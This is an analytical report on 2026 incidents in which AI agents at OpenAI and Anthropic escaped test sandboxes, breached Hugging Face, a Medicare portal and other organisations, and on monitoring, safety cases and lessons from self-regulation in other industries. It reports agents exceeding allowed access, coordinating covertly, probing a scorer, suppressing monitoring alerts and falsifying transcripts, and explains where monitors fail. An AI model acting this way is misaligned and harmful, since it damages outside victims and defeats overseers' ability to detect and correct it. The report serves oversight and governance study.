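An alert is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. At OpenAI, responders have 30 minutes from receiving an alert to rule out a false alarm, and the authority to order a pause if they can't. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI designed the system to alert its safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting something. Up to an hour may therefore pass between detection and the pause, though in the September breach the alert and the first human review together took under 20 minutes. The hour starts when a monitor detects the activity,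 which may be long after the activity began.

OpenAI says it is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It eventually wants the system to shut down runs automatically in severe cases. This seems the right direction, because an agent can do a lot in an hour. But an automatic shutdown with many false alarms would be expensive, and staff would be tempted to loosen it.

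Some safeguards have to be in place before a run begins, and a safety case can set out why they are enough. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Each case covers a system only in a given context, so an argument that holds for a chatbot may fail once the same model has internet access.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea from deployment to development, including training and fine-tuning. OpenAI adopted this for its own frontier training runs in its September 2026 post.

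A safety case for training can't show that the finished model behaves well, because that model doesn't exist yet. It has to rely mostly on the safeguards around the model, arguing that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitors will notice if it does, and that staff will stop it in time. Evidence from earlier models helps, but it gets weaker as the new model becomes more capable than they were. A good safety case would also specify what would cause it to be reopened, such as the model cheating more often as training goes on. If OpenAI judges its own safety cases, they add rigour but don't provide an independent check.

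Public information suggests that the industry's safety practices still need to improve a great deal. In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that Adler founded with another former OpenAI employee, Page Hedley, graded five companies on six practices, including how they contain and monitor their models and how much outside review they allow. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google a D+, xAI a D− and Meta an F, according to La Nación's *De OpenAI a Meta*.

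Guidelight based the grades on dozens of reports about the companies' practices, so they measure what is public. A company that monitors well but publishes little would score badly, and one that publishes good plans may not follow them. Guidelight tried to allow for this by marking Google down because it had not yet implemented its latest plans. It found few concrete plans at xAI and Meta. Adler told the paper that companies need more active defence, which costs more and causes more friction. His organisation writes standards for controlling AI, so he has a stake in the argument, but the friction he describes is real. OpenAI puts the extra computing power for monitoring at about 20%, which gives some idea of the cost.

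### What monitors miss

Monitoring can catch problems only in the activity it covers. Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the attack. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may slightly overstate the system's performance, because OpenAI improved its monitors partly by using what it learned from the investigation. An alert also does not guarantee a response. Staff saw some of the warning signs in late May, but the company did not understand them.

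Gaps in coverage can matter more than the monitors' errors. Suppose monitors cover 90% of runs and catch 99% of the serious acts in them, and that such acts are equally common in the unmonitored 10%. About 11% of all serious acts would go unnoticed. Making the monitors perfect would only lower that to 10%, while extending them to every run would lower it to 1%.

Alerts can also overwhelm the people who receive them. Suppose monitors on the same 30,000 agents raise one false alarm per 1,000 agent-days, or 30 a day. With one real incident every 33 days on average, responders would see about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. If each false alarm took 30 minutes to clear, clearing them would take the team 15 hours a day. OpenAI's rule helps because it requires responders to establish that an alarm is false rather than assume it. But after several hundred false alarms in a row, responders will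 start to reach that conclusion too easily.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning have a further weakness, because the reasoning may not reflect what the model is doing. Fortune notes that research, including some by Anthropic, has found that written reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motivations or goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knows about this and has designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in their reasoning. Such training should help, but in OpenAI's own tests, Astra could shape its reasoning on instruction far more often than its predecessor.

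Reviewing the records afterwards is difficult too. Sam Manning, Chan's colleague at GovAI, said agents in the July incident had tried to hide what they had done and modify their reasoning transcripts, as Gioino reported. Chan called the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable".

Finally, an agent may interfere with the monitor itself. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. California's lawsuit against the company cites both disclosures, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the state was singling the company out for a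 challenge every major AI company has identified, and pointed to the safeguards and reports OpenAI has produced since July.

The spokesperson is probably right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI. The more an agent is permitted to change the systems a monitor runs on, the less anyone can trust the monitor. Engineers can reduce the problem by keeping monitors and their records out of the agents' reach. But agents now help write and run much of a developer's internal software, so keeping them separate from the monitors takes continual work.

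### The case for repairing models in use

When a model runs continuously, a company can watch what happens and correct it, which a check before release does not allow. OpenAI did this after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. It finished rolling out the update on a Friday, and by Sunday real use had made it clear that something was wrong, which the tests before launch had not settled. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the effect and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025), a blogger who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

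This argument is strong when faults are visible and reversible. If a company had to wait months for permission to change a model, it would also have to wait months to fix one. Frequent updates are safer than rare ones if each is small and the company watches closely and is ready to restore the previous version.

This repair process works less well for internal agents. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users who could complain about flattery, but if an internal agent misbehaves, often only the company's staff and monitors can notice. Transformer describes an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and put it back into internal use, as the repair process intends. But the company apparently took at least ten weeks to tell the public,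 and until then outsiders could not judge whether the repair was adequate.

Restoring an old version also does not undo harm already done, such as any rash decisions people made on the flattering model's advice. The problem would be far larger if a model copied its own weights to a server outside the company's control, because shutting down the original would leave the copy running. A 30-minute rule is too slow to prevent this. The system would have to block the copying before it took effect, and the automatic shutdown that OpenAI is working towards does not exist yet.

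## What failed inside the companies in the incidents of 2026?

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop its agents before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Its staff saw warning signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The work continued after the first two and stopped for about two days after the third.

Most of what outsiders know about those decisions comes from OpenAI's own account, published on 26 August. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research studied how the agents behaved, but their remit did not include OpenAI's internal investigation or its planned remedies.

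### From the first warning to disclosure

In May, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Many of their agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with each other. On 12 May, one agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note requesting it on an internal service that supplied software to the test environments. Other agents found the note and began using the service to exchange messages. By 26 May, agents were also using it to reach the internet. In separate research that day, agents used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed to create material on the platform. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this with the July attack.

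Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with some of the forbidden internet access. Training continued.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. Responders correctly traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the software service as a message board and to move through the network, but the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. The agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before.

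On 4 July the agents' heavy use knocked the service out. Staff investigated the next day, found signs that an intruder had taken it over, and opened a security incident. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the known weakness and reported it to the supplier. Rebuilding the service removed the message board as a side effect. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the end of 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

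On 9 July the agents took over a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. Over the next two days they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number of agents on the message board at roughly 1,200, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Those on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

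Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July and concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems. Staff began stopping the evaluation runs that day. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and had already replaced two of those credentials. Its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server, which could have led it to OpenAI without OpenAI's help. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

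### Which functions failed

Escalation means passing a warning to people with the authority to act on it. By 5 July, different people at OpenAI had seen agents communicating, reaching the internet and moving through the network, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or grasp what the communication meant. They treated the problem as a compromised server, repaired it, and allowed the tests to restart. This was a competent response to a security flaw, but it did not change the agents' behaviour.

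*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security consultancy IANS, also points to gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI's explanation is that misbehaving agents do not fit neatly into either its safety or its security categories, and that recognising them can take several specialist teams. Its new escalation plan will list triggers, including unauthorised coordination between agents. That trigger would have covered what the internal team saw in May.

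Acting in May might also have produced a better-behaved model. The model mainly responsible for the attack was trained while the first message board was open. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, and thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to them in July.

Monitoring was a separate failure, because OpenAI had not switched on its reasoning monitors for these evaluations. OpenAI says its current system would have paged staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but this claim rests on its own retrospective test, which METR's investigation did not cover. That alert may also have come too late for the Modal customer, whose program the agents had taken over about 44 hours before the Hugging Face break-in.

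Staff had already received one alert two weeks before the break-in and another six days before it. But a page from the new monitor would have made it harder for an on-call engineer to decide that the test could continue, because agents sometimes wrote plainly that they were attacking a real company.

The people who set up the evaluation had also weakened the safeguards. They had to remove the classifiers that block hacking requests to measure the model's full skill, but a company can do that and still keep a protection that confines the model to its target. OpenAI sells customers a tool in which a second model reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, but this tool was off during the evaluation. In preliminary experiments after the attack, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tried it on.

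The design of the test made matters worse. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the test's creators had suggested that some might be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained its agents to persist, and allowed some of them far more reasoning than its customers get. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

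The security engineers responsible for containment had cut the agents' direct connection to the internet, but many research jobs shared one internet-connected service and the credentials for using it. On 5 and 6 July the engineers closed the weakness they had found, but the agents found another in about two days. After the attack, OpenAI removed the service from that research environment and began building overlapping barriers, so that one compromised service should no longer provide a way out.

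An early test of OpenAI's new controls came on 20 September, when another model in training reached an outside chatbot. Monitors and staff detected the breach within 20 minutes, much faster than in July, and it did much less damage. But an automatic "kill switch" failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. If OpenAI classed the alert among its most severe, that is far longer than the 30 minutes its August rule allows.

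### Anthropic and the shared testing partner

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cyber evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the results. Among 141,006 runs where Claude could have reached the internet, the company found six in which the model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the first day of the search and had found all three incidents by the second day.

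Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 of the records at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one of the six. But Anthropic had the records and could search them in two days. Nobody had done so in the roughly three months since the first break-in. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

The harm was real, though smaller than at Hugging Face. In one case, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, malicious software Claude had published ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it.

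All three incidents happened in test environments run by Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. Anthropic concedes that either company could have caught this by checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs during the tests. Evaluation staff and whoever oversees outside suppliers were responsible for the failure, since Anthropic had relied on an assumption about Irregular's network that nobody verified.

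OpenAI had a similar problem with the same supplier. On 29 July Irregular told the company that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website during a test that should have been offline. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real web address, as in one of Anthropic's cases. OpenAI (2026) adds that Irregular had reported related incidents involving other labs in the same environment, but does not name those labs. PBS has reported a similar event involving Meta's agents.

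The cases that came from Irregular's environment share a cause, so they are closer to one failure with several customers than to several independent failures. That makes them weaker evidence of a pattern across the industry, even though several developers had agents break into real systems within a few months. It is still troubling that a single supplier's mistake could affect competing companies at once. Each company had an interest in finding the mistake, but Anthropic, at least, did not find it until after the Hugging Face attack.

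AISI, a government tester, made a comparable mistake. In the runs described earlier, its staff deliberately gave agents internet access and forbade certain targets, but didn't spell out how the agents could use the open internet. Agents from OpenAI and another lab then went beyond the exercise. AISI's security monitoring detected this on 28 July, three days after the evaluation started, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. That response was much faster than OpenAI's earlier that month. Commercial pressure cannot explain AISI's mistake, because it had no product to launch.

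### Telling the people affected

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an unreleased OpenAI model was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records or personal information. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs.

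The company emailed the responsible Australian agency on 10 September, using an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff didn't read the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the main national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, according to government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, and Australia was partly responsible for that delay.

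| Incident | Who noticed first | Time from break-in to telling the victim | Time from discovery to telling the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day |
| Three organisations breached by Claude | Anthropic | Three to four months for the earliest | 3 days |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | 84 days | At least 29 days |

The last column is the most useful for judging how a company behaves once it knows about a problem. OpenAI knew of a way into a government system for at least 29 days while the government was unaware of it. Anyone else who found the same weakness in that time could have used it. Anthropic gave notice within three days, which suggests that a company can act much faster, although Anthropic had far fewer records to work through.

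Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called its method of notification unacceptable, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. That reason has some merit, because a vague or mistaken warning can send a victim's staff looking for the wrong thing. But an early warning does not have to be complete, and Kwon conceded that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

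Outsiders sometimes reported incidents before the companies did. In early September Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers soon found more such sites. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had edited a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki almost 30 times from May to July.

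OpenAI officials had reportedly known about the German wiki for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes a CNBC post that attributes this claim to unnamed people, so it is weaker evidence than the Australian documents. The volunteers' finds are easier to verify because the agents left their messages on public websites. Agents that broke into a closed system would leave far less for volunteers to find.

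The companies' first accounts also left out some of the misbehaviour they later acknowledged, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. This is common in security investigations and need not mean that anyone hid anything, but an early statement about the extent of an incident is best treated as a minimum.

### What "tens of thousands of incidents" means

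In *Scoop*, an Axios article of 26 September, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Her unnamed sources counted cases in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as getting around a restriction, trying to leave a sandbox or trying to avoid monitoring. The count included unsuccessful attempts. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

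Some of the incidents counted came from tests in which staff were trying to make the model misbehave. Mills's sources said that others had occurred in the real world, although Mother Jones retold the story as one about internal safety testing.

A large total is unsurprising given how many tests the companies run. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where escaping was the only way to complete the task. As a hypothetical example, a company that ran a million tests and found a problematic step in 2% of them would have 20,000 incidents to examine. The total therefore reflects how often models try to get past their restrictions more than how much damage they do.

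The number of organisations a developer has had to warn is a better measure of the effect on outsiders. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Some of these incidents may not have been successful breaches, but the number is far larger than the handful of outside victims discussed in OpenAI's August report on the attack.

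OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records. A smaller developer might not be able to afford that, and would then find fewer incidents to report.

### Engineering faults or a structural weakness?

The companies argue that these were engineering faults and that they found and fixed them. Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. It points out that the newest of the three models stopped once it identified its target as real. That is encouraging, but it is one run, and Anthropic warns against reading much into the comparison with the other two models. According to Mills, some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face attack as a one-off because the tests were unusual and the controls have since improved.

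Many of the faults have known remedies. Staff can check whether a test network is offline, switch on the monitors they already have, and remove impossible tasks or give agents a proper way to decline them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives this view some support. As of June 2026, none of the agents it listed had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had used it.

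The July attack weakens that support a little. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as though they had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records. Even so, agents were now researching how to tamper with the evidence that investigators use.

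The companies also deserve credit for disclosure. The victims in Anthropic's case might never have learned of the break-ins if the company had not looked for them, and OpenAI reported the Medicare breach voluntarily, though late. Punishing every company that reports an incident could discourage others from looking for their own.

Critics think the same record shows a structural weakness. In each company, the people who run a test, or colleagues who depend on its results, decide whether a warning is serious enough to stop it. The drawbacks of stopping are immediate, while the harm from continuing may fall on someone outside the company. On 27 June, this arrangement allowed an on-call team to continue an evaluation after seeing its agents move through the network. Nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that commercial pressure influenced that decision. The staff may simply have misjudged it,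 but no outsider was in a position to object.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, calls the present system for protecting the public "deeply insufficient". According to Mother Jones, she believes that addressing this means reducing companies' incentives to keep developing under pressure from profit and geopolitical competition. Competition could help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both expanded their monitoring only after an incident, but it explains less about AISI, which made a similar mistake without those incentives.

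In early August the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. That was fair at the time, especially as Anthropic's cases all came from one supplier. The Medicare breach and the wiki messages were unrelated to that supplier's mistake, but both involved, or apparently involved, OpenAI. The evidence for a structural weakness is therefore strongest at OpenAI, good at Anthropic and limited for the rest of the industry. Other developers may have had fewer incidents, or they may have searched less.

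The order of the discoveries supports the critics. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that followed the same attack. OpenAI's alert on 19 July would probably have uncovered its agents' activity anyway. But before the attack, neither company appears to have planned to search months of old tests for break-ins that no victim had reported.

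Better engineering can make such break-ins rarer and shorter, but the developer still has to decide to look for them and tell the victims. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email. An agency in that position relies on the developer to search its own records, recognise a breach, and report it while the agency can still act.

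## How has self-checking worked in other industries?

Chemical makers, aircraft manufacturers and nuclear operators have been trusted to check much of their own safety work, and researchers and official investigators have found a mixed record. Self-checking worked best where an outsider could verify the result and penalize the company if it was bad.

### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. In principle, a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of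 wastes" by using less office paper. By the time *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked, the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

The study covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, using the reports of toxic emissions that American law requires from manufacturing plants. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and products. It then tested whether members improved faster than non-members relative to those predictions.

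In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than other firms. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though this stricter method had little data to draw on because few firms joined or left the programme during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' progress, but weaker evidence that it slowed them down. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier.

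Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in those years, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that it would probably have made without joining. Only the comparison with non-members reveals this. Companies with worse emissions than their peers were more likely to join, and membership made them harder to tell apart from cleaner firms.

Membership does, however, appear to have reduced accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The larger estimate assumes that regulators' pressure over pollution affected accidents only by making firms more likely to join, which is debatable.

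One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the emissions. If so, a voluntary programme helps most with harms that the company would have to pay for. The earlier calculation about delay leads to the same conclusion for AI.

Responsible Care's managers responded to the criticism by changing the programme. By 2002 they had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 members also needed third-party certification. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of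 third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Neither result proves that certification did nothing, but it evidently guarantees very little.

### Pollution audits: who picks and pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests why. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to submit yearly reports by certified outside auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. The rules looked strict, since auditors could lose certification for a false report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

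Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and they assigned about half of them at random to a new system for two years:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of taking measurements.
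- Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

The other plants kept the old system, and engineers rechecked a sample of them too toward the end of the second year. The results for particulates, a common air pollutant, are below.

| Share of readings just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | Auditors' reports | Independent rechecks |
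|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit, while rechecks found that 59% exceeded it. Many auditors had apparently not measured anything, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost much more to do properly. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings, and the new system reduced this rate by about 80%.

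Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so their honesty depended heavily on who chose, paid and checked them. Random rechecks can have a strong effect even when fairly rare. If each reading has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked.

Plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the fact that the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten, so an honest report could have serious consequences.

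The experiment tested the package as a whole, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but that comparison was not randomised. Results from two years in one state may also be a poor guide to other industries.

### Aviation: certifiers on the manufacturer's payroll

Aircraft makers in the United States employ some of the people who certify their aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some certification work to these employees because it lacks the staff, and often the detailed knowledge, to do it all itself. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees while developing the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

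Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, software that pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not recover. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted activation within about four seconds. In its 2020 report on the crashes, the US House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, and the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

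The committee also obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing's authorised representatives. Of those who answered, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These employees had a formal duty to the regulator, which safety researchers at AI companies do not have.

Fragmented information was also part of the problem. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and several FAA engineers did not learn of the change. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that disconnected groups at the FAA had each received pieces of information about the system, so few people could see what it meant. OpenAI had a similar problem before the attack on Hugging Face, when different people saw separate signs of what its agents were doing.

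The FAA has delegated work to manufacturers' employees for decades, during which American airline travel became extremely safe. Investigators who start from a disaster find the warnings that mattered and may overlook the many that these employees handled well. In its 2020 reform, Congress kept the system, and with it the manufacturers' expertise. To give the employees some protection from their employers, it required the FAA to approve each of them and prohibited supervisors from interfering with them.

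### Nuclear power: the best case for self-regulation

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many from other operators, to inspect each plant. It shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives, so an executive with a badly run plant has to face the people whose businesses that plant endangers.

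Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO in 1994, considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The main reason, as his title *Hostages of Each Other* suggests, was that another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public and the regulator against every reactor in the country. Chemical companies shared some of this exposure. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, found that one chemical company's accident could harm others and that this spillover decreased after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. This could be because members became safer, or because membership reassured outsiders whether or not safety improved. The accident figures support the first explanation, while the emissions figures support the second.

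INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had the power to order shutdowns. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of an operator, and that the commission then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Responsible Care had nothing comparable, and antitrust law often limits how far a trade association can punish its members. Nuclear operators also competed much less than chemical companies, because regulation protected many of them from rivals, so they could share embarrassing lessons without losing customers.

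The evidence for INPO is less rigorous than the evidence from Gujarat. Every American operator joined, so there is no comparison group, and the commission tightened its own rules in the same period. INPO and the commission also both missed, over years of inspections, a large cavity that acid had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers at the plant found it in 2002.

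In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King, who worked on both of the chemical studies, says effective programmes tend to have outside pressure that can discipline members, clear and impartial checks, and a forum for revising the rules. AI companies already revise their rules often, but outside pressure and impartial checks are harder to arrange.

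### Cosmetic compliance

Kimberly Krawiec, an American law professor, used the term "cosmetic compliance" in 2003 for programmes that produce policies, training and records without changing what the company does. Courts and prosecutors may treat a company more leniently if it has a compliance programme, but they find it hard to tell a good programme from a bad one. A company can therefore get much of the legal benefit from a cheap, cosmetic programme.

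This can happen without deliberate deception, even when managers believe in the programme and its staff work hard at it. King and Lenox make the same point about chemical companies that adopted the codes but changed little, whether through deceit or naivety.

Documents are poor evidence of whether a compliance programme works, because effective and ineffective programmes both produce them. The best test is to measure conduct independently and compare it with what the company reported, as the engineers did in Gujarat. The auditors' invented readings there clustered just under the limit. A similar warning sign at an AI company would be capability scores that repeatedly fell just below a threshold, although each developer releases too few models for anyone to be sure of such a pattern.

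A second sign is whether the company ever gives anything up because of the programme. On this measure, the AI companies have a better record than Responsible Care had in its first decade. OpenAI restricted work on Astra after its August tests and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, both at some expense. Those decisions are hard to reconcile with a purely cosmetic programme, but a company can have a real programme for one risk and a cosmetic one for another. Before July 2026, for example, OpenAI had working monitors but had not switched them on for the evaluations that led to the attack.

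Other signs are less visible from outside, such as how many problems staff report, how many the company fixes by its own deadline, and whether people who bring bad news keep their jobs. Few reports can mean that little goes wrong or that employees have stopped speaking up. An investigator would have to interview employees to find out which.

### What internal audit would add

Banks and other large companies use "three lines of defence" to try to prevent cosmetic compliance. The first line is the operating staff, who take risks in their daily work and are responsible for controlling them. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who set limits and challenge the first line. The third is the internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs.

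At a frontier developer, the engineers and researchers who train and run models are the first line. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is roughly the second, since it judges other people's work against the company's rules. The third line is mostly missing, and safety staff cannot easily fill it because they would be checking safeguards that they or their colleagues designed.

Gomez and colleagues published a proposal in December 2025 that would fill this gap. A chief audit executive would plan audits around the company's largest risks, the board would approve the plan, and the auditors would report their findings directly to the board. The auditors would be separate from the product and safety teams, and their pay would not depend on launches. Anyone who moved from a safety team would have to wait before auditing controls they had helped build.

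Of the three kinds of audit described earlier (of models, of the systems around them and of governance), governance audits are the cheapest and their findings last longest, but they can fail to reflect the actual state of the technology. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented its risks and incident procedures but failed to repair known weaknesses, which attackers exploited in 2017. An audit therefore has to check some of the technical systems as well as the governance records.

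Auditors need access to logs, code and unreleased models, which are harder to share than policies and organisation charts. Employees can examine this material inside the company's secured systems, which is the strongest argument for keeping the audit team in-house. Outsiders have more credibility and have seen how other companies work, but each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. Gomez and colleagues favour having an internal chief audit executive run the programme and hire outside specialists for particular reviews. The executive could reserve the most sensitive material for employees.

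The hardest choice is how often to audit. High-risk areas in most industries are audited about once a year, but major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so about three would come out between audits. Even a rapid review, which gives only limited assurance, takes six to eight weeks, longer than OpenAI took to clear Astra. Internal auditors would therefore struggle to check each launch in time. They would do better to audit the launch process and slower-changing controls, such as access rights, and use automated checks to detect changes between audits.

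### Which weaknesses would remain

Internal audit would have had a fair chance of catching several of the failures of 2026. An auditor at OpenAI would have found the gap by asking for a list of all evaluations in which models used tools and checking which ones had monitoring. At Anthropic, an auditor could have asked who had verified that Irregular's test network was offline. Auditors ask such questions routinely, but a team busy running the test can easily miss them.

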